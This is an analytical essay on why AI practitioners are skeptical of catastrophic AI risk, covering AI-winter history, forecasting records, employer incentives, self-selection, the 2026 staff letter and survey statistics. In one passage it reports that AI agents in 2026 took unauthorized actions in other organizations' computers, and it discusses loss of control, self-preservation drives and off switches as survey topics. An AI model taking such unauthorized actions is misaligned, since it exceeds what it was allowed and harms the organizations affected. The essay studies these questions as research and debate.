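Older researchers were already nervous near the peak of the boom. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a panel discussion at AAAI's 1984 conference. Drew McDermott of Yale opened it with a worst case, in which the military's autonomous vehicles fail, every start-up collapses, and researchers rename their projects because nobody will fund anything called AI. He said that some people called this an "AI Winter", and that he didn't expect even a mild one. His Yale colleague Roger Schank was more worried, because large companies had filled their new AI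 groups with people who had barely studied the subject. He expected the companies' executives to blame AI when the groups disappointed them. Schank also admitted that he had once given himself ten years to solve certain problems and had run out of time.

Grosz (2005) recalls in *Whither AI* that by 1993–95 the euphoria of the AI boom had gone, various expectations had not come true, and people in the field still worried about an AI winter.

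### From hype to risk

In 1984, Mitch Waldrop, a journalist at Science, spoke to AI researchers after spending several days discussing AI with members of the public. He described the public's exaggerated fears as the "flip side" of their exaggerated expectations. They were afraid of surveillance, unemployment and a society that treated people as cogs. Waldrop said that these fears were not groundless and that the field should take a position on them. But someone who sees fear of AI as another form of hype may discount the fears along with the expectations.

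AAAI returned to the subject in 2008 by convening a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng and Thomas Dietterich, who later declined the AI Impacts survey. The panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), report in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. The group suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. The chairs contrasted AI with genetic engineering in 1975, when molecular biologists met at Asilomar to deal with urgent dangers. They wrote that AI researchers openly called their own progress "somewhat disappointing in its pace". Past disappointment had thus become a reason for feeling little urgency, although the panel wanted more research on how to verify the behavior of complex systems.

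Ng reached a similar conclusion without mentioning the past. In a 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he compared trying to stop AI from turning evil with "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars", and said he worked on neither. He was still making the comparison in 2017 (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017). Ng allowed that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but he thought nobody could do useful work on the problem yet because human-level AI would need very different algorithms. His evidence was that translation programs had been trained on far more text than any person could read in a lifetime and still translated worse than people.

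Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory and a founder of the robot maker iRobot, wrote in MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017) that people had overestimated AI in the 1960s and the 1980s and were doing so again. He argued that mistaken predictions make people afraid of things that won't happen, including an AI with alien values that tries to destroy humanity. One of the mistakes is assuming that a trend will continue. The storage on a $400 iPod grew from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007. At that rate it would have reached about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but growth stopped once people could carry all their music, and the best iPhone in 2017 had 256 gigabytes.

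In 2021 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gave a fuller explanation of the cycle in "Why AI Is Harder Than We Think". She argued that researchers keep mistaking success at a narrow task for a step toward general intelligence, and that they underestimate the abilities people use effortlessly, such as common sense.

### Testing the inference

The history supports skepticism about catastrophic AI risk only if each of these steps holds:

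1. Past claims that human-level AI was imminent failed.
2. Present claims resemble them.
3. So present claims will probably fail.
4. So a catastrophe caused by AI is remote.

Retellings exaggerate the founders' failed forecasts and the number of people who made them. When Simon wrote that machines could do any work, he added that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but he vehemently denied saying it. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications include no estimate of when human-level AI would arrive. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines taking over was a problem "a long way in the future". When Minsky offered bets in 1961 on what computers would eventually do,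 Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it.

The best evidence of ordinary opinion is a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field. When asked when computers would show adult human intelligence, 27% of them said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said in more than 50. Well over half were too optimistic, but the forecast of the largest group, who expected it after 2022, hasn't failed.

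The expert-systems boom is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of its promoters were promising useful software for narrow tasks. In the collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser examined, only three individual predictions of human-level AI were made between 1971 and 1992, all extrapolated from computing power. So there is one clear episode in which leading researchers wrongly predicted human-level AI. There might be three, on a generous count that includes the 1980s and the driverless cars that companies promised for the 2010s.

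Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of how much three failures can prove. It starts by treating every possible success rate as equally likely. After n failures and no successes, the probability that the next attempt fails is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

This puts the chance of another failure at 67% after one failure, 75% after two and 80% after three. On this record alone, present claims would still have about a one-in-five chance of being right. A skeptic can fairly reply that the estimated chance of success should start lower because bold forecasts tend to fail in every field, but that argument relies on much more than the history of AI.

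A thousand practitioners who cite the same three episodes have only three episodes of evidence between them, and their agreement doesn't make that evidence more reliable. Most also know the history second-hand, since a researcher who was 25 in 1990 turned 61 in 2026 and the field has grown enormously since deep learning took off in 2012. Younger practitioners learned about the AI winters from textbooks, older colleagues and posts such as *Selected Quotes from "The Dark Ages of AI Panel Discussion"* (2019), in which a blogger selected remarks from the 1984 panel that he thought described "the feelings of many an AI researcher today".

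The memory may also have influenced what experts were willing to say. Muehlhauser concludes that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility after about 1973, partly because the early embarrassment had taught them caution. Daniel Crevier's history of the field describes veterans in the 1980s warning younger colleagues against overclaiming. If researchers lose credibility for predicting too much but not for predicting too little, their profession will sound more skeptical than its members are. It is hard to tell how much the memory still affects practitioners' private estimates, since the evidence comes mainly from memoirs, histories and the statements of prominent people.

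Present claims do resemble the old ones in some ways. Many come from people with something to sell, and researchers still have no accepted theory of what general intelligence requires. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI in which the experts' forecasts looked just like those of non-experts and like earlier failures. (Language models drafted most of this RAND report, and human researchers revised and fact-checked it.)

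But the evidence behind the claims has changed. The founders extrapolated from programs that worked on simplified problems. Today's forecasters have systems that many people use for a wide range of work, and measured trends such as METR's. Those trends might end, as the iPod's did, but a critic has to explain why they would.

Some critics in the 1960s did give reasons. In a 1965 report, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the methods AI researchers were using, and Muehlhauser judges his criticisms largely correct. Muehlhauser thinks that if he had spent more than 40 hours studying the field at the time, his views would probably have been closer to Shannon's and Pierce's than to Simon's and Minsky's, though he can't be certain in hindsight. If he is right, the lesson of the 1960s for practitioners is to examine the methods behind a forecast rather than dismiss all bold forecasts alike.

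A premature forecast can also come true later. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion within ten years, and it took 40. The same fourfold delay would move his 1960 forecast about human work from 1980 to 2040. One case is not enough to base a prediction on, but it shows that past failures are compatible with an arrival date that many practitioners would live to see. Brooks has conceded that some predictions he once cited as failures aged well when given 37 more years.

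The last step, from a distant arrival to an unlikely catastrophe, confuses when human-level AI will come with how dangerous it will be. Suppose the failed forecasts persuade someone to lower the probability that it arrives within 20 years from 50% to 20%. If that person thinks it would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the probability that it arrives within 20 years and causes one falls from 5% to 2%. But if such systems will almost certainly arrive one day, the long-run probability of catastrophe remains close to 10%, unless people use the extra time to make them safer. The forecasts of the 1960s failed because no human-level machine arrived when predicted, so their failure is no evidence about how dangerous one would be.

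Ng's comparison with Mars avoids this problem because it is about priorities. Whether early safety work can be useful is a separate question, and the AAAI panel, which included Ng, was more hopeful about that than he was.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Experts have also been too pessimistic. MIT Technology Review's *Unthinking Machines* (2011) reports that several founders of AI and cognitive science met at MIT in May 2011 and harshly criticized the field's lack of progress over the previous few decades. Minsky asked why nobody could send robots to repair Japan's damaged nuclear reactors. The founders were judging the past, and Minsky's complaint was reasonable, but AlexNet won the ImageNet contest the following year.

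Selman, in *Intelligence Explosion*, recalls that the AAAI panel's members found warnings from outside the field too alarmist. Within five years, he reports, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines had at last begun to see and hear. He notes that researchers had not predicted deep learning's success and that many had moved away from neural networks. A practitioner who remembers this could draw the opposite lesson, that the field sometimes gives up on an idea too early.

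In his 2017 essay, Brooks wrote that a system able to label a photograph "people playing Frisbee in a park" had no chance of answering questions such as whether a person can eat a Frisbee. That was true of the image labelers of the time, but chatbots that accept pictures now answer such questions routinely. He also called the success of deep learning an isolated event. In January 2024 he warned that another AI winter might be "just around the corner", as the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) reported. Investment in AI has kept growing since.

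Single examples are easy to cherry-pick, so systematic checks are more useful. Levermore (2023) compared the milestone forecasts from AI Impacts' 2016 survey with what had happened since. AI had advanced faster than the researchers expected in text generation and coding, which are central to today's systems, but more slowly in game playing and robotics. This doesn't suggest that experts always underestimate AI. Levermore thought the researchers had been fairly good at judging which areas would advance fastest.

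More recent evidence points further toward underestimation. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, concluded in 2026 that its median expert was underestimating progress. AI Impacts' respondents also came to expect faster progress, with their median date for machines that outperform people at every task moving 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

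In 2025, François Chollet and his colleagues introduced ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of puzzles that test reasoning on unfamiliar problems, as a harder successor to a test he had designed to defeat memorization. By February 2026, Sarma and colleagues report, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was already scoring about 85%. They can't tell whether such scores reflect better abstract reasoning or better exploitation of the puzzles' format. They also point out that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so their errors may be correlated. If so, several groups moving their predicted dates earlier at the same time is weaker evidence than it appears.

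Faster progress mainly affects estimates of when dangerous abilities might arrive, though it could also raise the danger by leaving less time to prepare. But someone who thinks people will easily control advanced AI can accept all these corrections and still consider a catastrophe very unlikely.

### A stronger case from history

The skeptics' best current argument from history concerns the gap between what a system can do and what it does in the world. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) reviews the predictions about AI, robots, self-driving cars and spaceflight that he published in 2018, with dates attached, and has graded every year since. Many readers thought them very pessimistic, but he judges them slightly too optimistic overall. He had expected something big in AI no earlier than 2023 but did not foresee that it would be language models. He argues that research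 ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and economic change move at different speeds, and that people go wrong when they infer one from another.

Self-driving cars are his main example. Waymo's taxis seemed to work without people but still depended on them. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the taxis encountered thousands of dark traffic lights. They could treat these as stop signs but sometimes requested confirmation from a person. So many requests arrived at once that the replies came late, and stationary cars blocked intersections.

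AI programming tools give similar grounds for caution. Sarma and colleagues describe a METR trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish their work when they used early-2025 AI tools, though they believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

On this argument, even very capable systems will spread slowly and rely on human help for longer than their makers expect, even if AI keeps improving. Brooks applied this to catastrophe in 2017, when he wrote that people would live with less intelligent and less belligerent machines long before any superintelligence, and would adjust both the machines and the world along the way.

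Slow deployment would give people years of warning if a catastrophe required AI to run factories, armies and power grids. But a system could become dangerous inside the company that built it, and Sarma and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI speeds up AI research there before the economy changes much. Software also spreads faster than cars, and in 2026 AI agents were already taking unauthorized actions in other organizations' computers. Brooks doesn't expect safety to come by itself, and predicts that by 2036 language models will need many mechanisms "to keep them boxed in", most of which nobody has invented yet.

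## Employers, careers and self-selection

Practitioners' training and their field's history affect what they know and which arguments they trust. Their jobs could also give them a motive to doubt that AI poses a catastrophic risk. Most people who build AI systems for a living would lose something if the public came to see their work as a threat to humanity, so they might be slow to see it that way themselves.

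This suspicion covers four influences. Employees may own shares in the company whose products are being judged. Academics may need the company's grants, and its own scientists may need its permission to publish. Both groups may want to believe that their work does good. People who consider the work dangerous may never enter the field or may leave it, which can make the profession more skeptical of the risk even if nobody changes their mind.

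If these influences are strong and all favor skepticism, company staff should be more skeptical than academics, because more of their income and reputation depends on AI's success. Surveys, interviews and public letters now allow a rough test of that prediction.

### Pay and equity

An engineer whose shares would collapse if governments halted AI development has an obvious reason not to call for a halt. Whether the shares would change the engineer's private opinion is less clear, since that opinion has no effect on their value. Pay changes beliefs only indirectly, for example if someone who never voices a doubt gradually stops having it.

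There is some evidence that employees of AI companies have kept concerns from the public. The Hill reported that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed an open letter in 2024, six of them anonymously. They wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies. Public statements from these companies probably understated their employees' concern at the time. A confidential survey avoids most of this problem.

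Owning shares in an AI company also makes it comfortable to believe both that AI will become enormously capable and that people will keep control of it. Someone who holds both beliefs can still give a higher probability of catastrophe than an outsider. Suppose an academic sees a 20% chance that superhuman AI will arrive in the coming decades and a 20% chance that people would lose control of it if it did, which makes 4% overall. A laboratory employee who sees an 80% chance of arrival but only a 10% chance of losing control gets 8%, even though both estimates suit a shareholder better than the academic's do.

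### Funding and permission to publish

Many academics depend on money from corporate sponsors, though they seldom own much of those companies. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares technology companies' funding of research with the tobacco industry's. After studies linked smoking to lung cancer in the early 1950s, the tobacco industry set up a council to pay for independent research. By 1986 the council had provided more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers. Most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco, and the people in charge, usually lawyers, refused proposals that acknowledged nicotine was addictive. The industry skewed the literature by choosing which questions to fund, even if the scientists were honest and competent.

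Abdalla and Abdalla found that the machine learning conference NeurIPS had at least two large technology companies at its highest sponsorship level every year from 2015, and later more than five. Between 2015 and 2019, all but one of its workshops on ethics or fairness had at least one organizer with a current or recent position at such a company, and the exception featured the heads of AI at four big banks. They also cite leaked documents in which Google's public relations staff told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research. They don't claim that the companies set out to influence academics, because there is no evidence comparable to what lawsuits revealed about the tobacco industry's intentions.

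Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured industry's growing share of AI research in a 2023 Science article, which Eastwood summarizes for MIT's business school.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs in North America who went to industry | 21% (2004) | almost 70% (2020) |
| Papers at leading AI conferences with an industry co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| Largest AI models that came from industry | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
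| Share of the time industry led on benchmarks, alone or with universities | 62% (before 2017) | 91% (since 2020) |

In 2021 companies spent more than $340 billion on AI worldwide, while US government agencies outside defense allocated $1.5 billion. Ahmed and his co-authors worry that research in the public interest will suffer, and that academics without access to large models won't be able to check companies' claims about those models.

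Both studies measure industry's influence on research, not researchers' views on catastrophic risk. Their figures would help explain skepticism only if the companies wanted researchers to be skeptical and researchers went along. The figures make it plausible that researchers would go along, but probably not all the companies want skepticism. According to NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans*, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind agreed in 2023 that the risk of extinction from AI should rank alongside pandemics and nuclear war, so researchers would not need to deny the risk to please them.

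In his 2018 article "Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool", Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, argued that companies could exploit skepticism about superintelligence to avoid regulation, as others had exploited doubts about tobacco, global warming and industrial chemicals. He thought most skepticism about superintelligence was honest. The method would probably work well, he argued, because the subject is uncertain and sincere skeptics are plentiful. Without changing any of their minds, a company could give these skeptics money and publicity until the public heard from them more often than from their worried colleagues. Baum was describing a possibility rather than a campaign he had found. His argument explains how skepticism could look more common than it is, but it doesn't explain why practitioners hold it.

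### Thinking well of one's own work

Yoshua Bengio changed his mind about the danger of AI late in his career. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (August 2023), he asked how rational colleagues who share humanist values could disagree so strongly about it. For most of his career he had not thought about harmful uses of his research, because the work seemed purely academic and its results far from human abilities. He now calls this "wrong and short-sighted", and he believes he paid too little attention to the possibility of losing control of superhuman AI.

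After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, he needed the whole winter and much of the spring to adjust. He told TIME that it was psychologically very hard to realize that work he had expected to benefit humanity might be catastrophic. He compared it to believing you have acted well all your life and then learning that you have been building a bomb.

Bengio's account helps explain why a researcher might resist the conclusion even without a financial interest. It is less clear that the pain he describes delayed him. When AI systems could do very little, a busy scientist had an ordinary reason not to think about losing control of them, and Bengio reconsidered within months of seeing one that could do much more. People who have changed their minds also tend to describe their old opinion as a failing.

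Researchers can also protect their self-respect without denying the danger. Qureshi introduces an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun, who has tried to find out why some laboratory staff build a technology they think might kill everyone. Some such staff think that the benefits outweigh the risk, that nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe without building it, or that a less responsible rival would build it anyway. According to the Czech site SMARTmania, Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks. People who reason this way may overestimate how much good they do while still giving catastrophe a high probability. Among safety researchers, a wish to feel useful even favors high estimates, since their work matters most if the danger is real.

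### Who enters and who leaves

Self-selection needs no self-deception at all. Suppose skeptics are r times as likely as worried people to enter a profession and stay in it. Then

skeptics per worried person inside = r × skeptics per worried person outside

If computer science students are evenly divided over catastrophic AI risk and skeptics are twice as likely to enter machine learning, two-thirds of the profession will be skeptics. Each may have reached that opinion independently, so their agreement need not come from a shared error, but skepticism will be more common among them than among equally capable people who chose other work. An observer who knew how much likelier skeptics were to enter the field could correct for this. Nobody has measured that ratio for machine learning, because surveys of practitioners can't reach people who never became practitioners.

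Self-selection may also favor people who worry about AI risk at some employers. Someone who expects superhuman AI to be dangerous has a strong reason to join a laboratory that says it is trying to make such AI safe. If worried people were four times as likely as skeptics to join, a population split evenly between the two groups would produce a staff that was 80% worried.

Several people have left laboratories over the danger. NDTV names Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in 2024, and Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril". Alex Turner left Google DeepMind for a different reason, an agreement with the Pentagon. Such exits attract attention but barely change the balance of opinion among those who remain. If half of a company's 1,000 employees were worried and 50 of them resigned, the worried share would fall only from 50% to 47%.

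### Comparing companies with universities

Karanam reports that about the same share of industry and academic respondents to the University College London survey named existential risk, which doesn't support the prediction about company staff. This counts against a large effect of working for a company, but opposite effects at the leading laboratories and at other companies could cancel out, and she gives no separate figure for the laboratories. For example, if a tenth of the industry respondents worked at a leading laboratory and 12% of them named existential risk, compared with 2.4% of the rest, the industry total would still be about 3.4%. In Field's 2025 survey, the small industry group was slightly more inclined than the academics to call catastrophic risks overstated.

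*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) does cover laboratory staff. In August and September 2025, the researchers interviewed 25 people about AI systems that could take over AI research. Seven worked at leading laboratories, which the study defines as xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and four had formerly worked at one. Nine were academics, and the other five came from other companies or nonprofits. David Krueger had advanced a version of the cultural explanation in 2023.

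Twenty of the 25 interviewees considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself. Most laboratory researchers saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvement. Academics more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas, and most of the interviewees who had little concern about the risks were academics. The difference between the two groups therefore contradicts the prediction.

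Some interviewees attributed the difference between universities and AI laboratories to what each rewards. A doctoral student said that anyone who raises catastrophic AI scenarios at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor said that skepticism is part of academic culture and that people who don't criticize seem not to know enough. Laboratory staff said that they discussed these scenarios regularly and that their leaders encouraged it. If these descriptions are typical, skepticism is rewarded in academic careers, and taking the subject seriously is rewarded at leading laboratories.

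The evidence is thin, however. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who found the subject silly had little reason to spend an hour on it. They recruited ten of the 25 participants through recommendations and contacts from an AI alignment training program, which also funded the study. The claim that academics fear losing funding if they talk about these scenarios came from a laboratory researcher, not an academic. A person can also expect AI to speed up AI research without expecting a catastrophe.

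### The letter and the warnings of 2026

On July 28, 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and more than 1,200 a day later, according to Fortune (2026). In the text, which the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories saw "a real risk" that AI would advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development. They gave no probability of extinction and did not ask for an immediate slowdown, so a researcher who put that probability at 1% could have signed.

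The GitHub user akrolsmir saved the list of signatories that day as *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Many worked outside safety teams, including people who train models or maintain infrastructure, a recruiter and several sales staff, so it is hard to dismiss the letter as the work of safety specialists. But nobody knows how many employees read it and declined to sign, and Google's 191 came from a very large workforce. The signatories also included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Staff at those three companies were agreeing with their bosses, which gave them a shared reason to sign. Agreeing with a boss also carries little career risk, although 267 people still signed anonymously.

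In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research on training models there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Evan Hubinger responded to the resignation by estimating a more than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade. His colleague Samuel Marks said that more senior employees are generally more concerned, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Nanda put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50%.

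These estimates can't substitute for a survey. Nanda and Irving gave theirs in video interviews by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior. SMARTmania reports that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that people from safety teams are overrepresented. An insider's estimate of 10% may also be less precise than it sounds. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that in AI labs such a number can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

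### Marketing, selection or knowledge?

A warning that a product could destroy the world also advertises the product's power. Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* raises this suspicion and quotes Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, who says people should distrust her because a laboratory pays her. Some of the more skeptical people Field and colleagues interviewed likewise said laboratories depend on investors and so exaggerate what their systems can do.

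Marketing may explain some of what executives say, but it doesn't explain well what their employees think. Coxon had nothing to sell when he resigned, and he wrote that executives and senior researchers tone down their fears for the press (Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his post). He could be wrong about his colleagues, but the anonymous laboratory staff in the 2025 interviews also took self-improving AI seriously. Companies that warn of extinction also invite regulation, which makes such warnings an unlikely way to sell software. Still, employees may come to believe their own company's marketing about how powerful its products will be.

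Self-selection has better support. Interviewees told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave academia to join the laboratories where the interviewees work, and people like Nanda say they stay because of the danger. But selection can't explain why someone who already works at a laboratory becomes more worried. According to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026), Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, wrote shortly before Coxon resigned that he was asking himself "for the first time" whether things were moving too fast, though he added that he wasn't sure.

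Changes of mind like Clark's fit the idea that insiders worry because they see new systems first. One researcher who had left a laboratory told Field and colleagues that people there remember what AI could do two years earlier and the arguments, since proved false, that it would not progress further. Like METR's measurements, this experience is better evidence of how fast AI improves than of whether people could control it.

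Marks's remark about senior staff doesn't settle what explains the gap. Senior employees may know more, but many also joined when few people except believers would have, and they have had longer to absorb the company's outlook. A better test would be to track opinion outside the laboratories. If early access to new systems explains the gap, academics should become more worried once they can use the same systems, whereas the gap should last if selection explains it.

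### Which way each group leans

The evidence favors a bias toward concern among staff at the leading laboratories, mainly because of self-selection and a company culture that takes extreme scenarios seriously. The size of this bias is unknown, and some of the concern may be based on sound knowledge. Pay may still make staff cautious in public and too confident that their own employer can manage the danger, but it has not made them, as a group, visibly more skeptical than academics.

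Academics seem to have a career incentive to be skeptical, because their reputations depend on colleagues and reviewers. The evidence for this is largely a few interviews, and the incentive can't be overwhelming, since Bengio came to take catastrophic risk seriously while working at a university.

Most companies that employ machine learning engineers are very different from Anthropic or OpenAI. An engineer who detects fraud for an insurance company has no financial stake in superintelligence and would lose little if governments restricted the most advanced systems, so the financial motive for skepticism is weak. The engineer also has less reason to think about losing control of AI, because nothing about a fraud detector suggests the possibility. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that Chinese AI companies similarly focus on applications and making money, and that people there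 widely doubt that an intelligence explosion is possible. If ordinary firms do lean toward skepticism, inattention is a more likely cause than financial interest. The evidence about these firms is the weakest of all, since the AI Impacts surveys leave out engineers who don't publish and the UCL results don't separate these firms from the laboratories.

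## Testing whether the culture explains the views

Training, benchmarks, memories of failed predictions and careers could each push practitioners toward skepticism, but a plausible mechanism may still have little effect. If professional culture is a strong common cause of skepticism, practitioners should judge the risk differently from comparable outsiders, and skeptics should keep giving the same few reasons. Opinion within the profession should be fairly uniform, and any shifts should happen across the whole group. Training and employer should also affect judgments of risk in similar ways in other professions. Existing data allow a rough check of each prediction.

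### Differences between groups

When Field asked experts in 2025 whether catastrophic risks are generally overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57 out of 5, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57, with a standard deviation of 1.19 across all respondents. The share of the variation that lies between groups is

η² = Σⱼ nⱼ(mⱼ − m)² / (N s²)

where nⱼ is the number of people in group j, mⱼ is that group's average, m is the overall average, N is the total number of people and s is the standard deviation. With 57 academics, 14 people in industry and 8 safety researchers, m is about 3.15 and η² about 21%. (With seven safety researchers, it is 19%.) This statement also divides the groups more than any of the other eight in the survey. The same calculation gives 14% for "we can always turn AIs off" and 1% for self-preservation drives.

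Nearly all of the 21% comes from the handful of safety researchers. Without them, η² falls to about 1%. The 0.30-point gap between academics and industry could easily be chance, because the samples are so small that the true difference could be anywhere from 0.4 points in the opposite direction to a full point in the same direction.

η² measures only differences between answers, so it misses any error that both groups share, and culture could matter even when η² is small. If the courses that academics and industry engineers both took raised everyone's answer by a point, the gap between the two groups would still be 0.30. An η² of 1% is therefore compatible with an error correlation ρ of zero and with a very high one.

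If two groups' averages on the same question differ by d, at least one of them must be wrong by d/2 or more. Academics and safety researchers differ by 1.70 points, so at least one group is off by 0.85 or more, assuming that "overstated" has a right answer on a five-point scale. This doesn't show which group is wrong, or whether the error comes from what its members learned or from people with certain opinions joining it. Safety researchers are a poor comparison group because many of them chose the job after becoming worried. Statisticians or control engineers would make a better one, since they have similar technical ability but didn't choose their work because of a view about AI.

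### Do skeptics repeat the same few reasons?

If skeptics rely on three unrelated arguments, each with a 30% chance of being mistaken, the chance that all three are mistaken is under 3%. If every skeptic relies on the same argument, the chance that they have all been misled is 30%, however many there are.

In its 2016 survey, AI Impacts collected researchers' reasons by asking them what people who worry about AI misunderstand. Grace (2017), in *What do ML researchers think you are wrong about?*, sorted the 74 written answers into categories and concluded that the first three categories were basically one view. On this view, AI looks impressive in a few examples but often fails on slight variations of them and needs very well specified problems, and because nobody knows how to make it general, human-level AI must be extremely far away. Other answers dealt with unemployment, sudden surprises,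 and machines that rule or fight people. Most of the 118 researchers who answered a multiple-choice version thought the concerns rested largely on misunderstandings.

Grace admits that the question was broad enough to cover both a professor's technical argument and a newspaper story about killer robots, so some respondents were probably correcting news coverage. She still deferred to them on the state of the technology and tentatively concluded that general AI was further away than she had thought. Their description of AI's limits was accurate for 2016 but fits today's systems poorly.

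Vael Gates gathered a fuller set of reasons in February and March 2022 by interviewing 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. According to *Interviews*, Gates picked 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. Gates presented arguments for taking the risk seriously and asked for a response. *Draft quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* reports that they split evenly over whether the arguments were valid. Those who rejected the arguments tended to expect that normal development would solve the problem, that testing and human oversight would catch it, or that designers would choose objectives that didn't create it. Interviewees who thought general AI would never arrive most often said they couldn't see it coming from current progress.

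Field then used the language model Claude to extract the main objections from 42 of these interviews, and reworded the nine most common as the statements in his survey. Respondents could also write comments. One called language models "non-agential", and another thought neural networks could never produce general AI. A third was more worried about "evil corporations" than evil machines.

| Reason | What it supports if it is correct |
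|---|---|
| General AI is far away, or needs a discovery nobody has made | Low priority today, but not a low probability in the long run |
| AI has no goals or motives of its own | A low probability that AI seizes control, but not that people misuse it |
| Testing, oversight or an off switch will prevent disaster | A low probability of catastrophe |
| Designers will choose safe objectives | A low probability of catastrophe |
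| Misuse, corporate power or slow damage to society is worse | Different priorities, with no estimate of the probability |
| The warnings rely on films or on extending a graph | Distrust of the arguments, with no estimate of the probability |

For nearly a decade, skeptics have relied mostly on about half a dozen reasons. The most durable is that human-level AI is still far off. Playtech reports that in the October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, 52.4% thought human-level AI needed a fundamental discovery, although 22.3% thought it already existed.

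These reasons vary enough to suggest that skeptics aren't simply repeating a single argument. A researcher who expects testing to catch every dangerous fault, for example, can be skeptical even if general AI is close. The most common reason, that general AI is far off, does the least to explain a low probability. Respondents to AI Impacts' five-way question are told to assume that high-level machine intelligence exists, so its distance shouldn't affect their answers, and apparently it doesn't. Between 2016 and 2023, the median date for such machines moved from 2061 to 2047, according to Portfolio, while the median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%. Researchers who cite distance therefore need another reason to expect high-level machine intelligence to turn out well.

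Grace suspected that AI researchers often assume nobody should worry about something decades ahead of time, and so mistakenly conclude that anyone who does worry must expect it soon.

People who give the same reason may have reached it independently rather than copied it from each other. Ten engineers who inspect a cracked bridge will all mention the crack. Surveys would be more informative if they included questions about where respondents first met an argument and what would make them give it up.

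### Opinion over time

Answers to the AI Impacts surveys vary between respondents and have changed over time, which would not happen if the culture fixed everyone's opinion. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that in the 2023 round, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. A year later, the median answer to the general extinction question had risen from 5% to 10%.

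*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) illustrates the effect of a much stronger common cause. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers, and the middle 90% of their estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk doesn't treat these estimates as independent judgments, since they probably reflect the developers' choices and the models' training data, including published polls of experts.

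The human answers vary far more than the language models' answers. If we assume, as a rough model, that the log odds of researchers' answers in 2023 followed a bell curve, their median of 5% and mean of 16.2% imply a standard deviation of about 2.4. A respondent one standard deviation above the median would then answer 37%, and a respondent one standard deviation below it would answer 0.5%. The language models' answers have a standard deviation of about 0.5 on the same scale, roughly a fifth as large.

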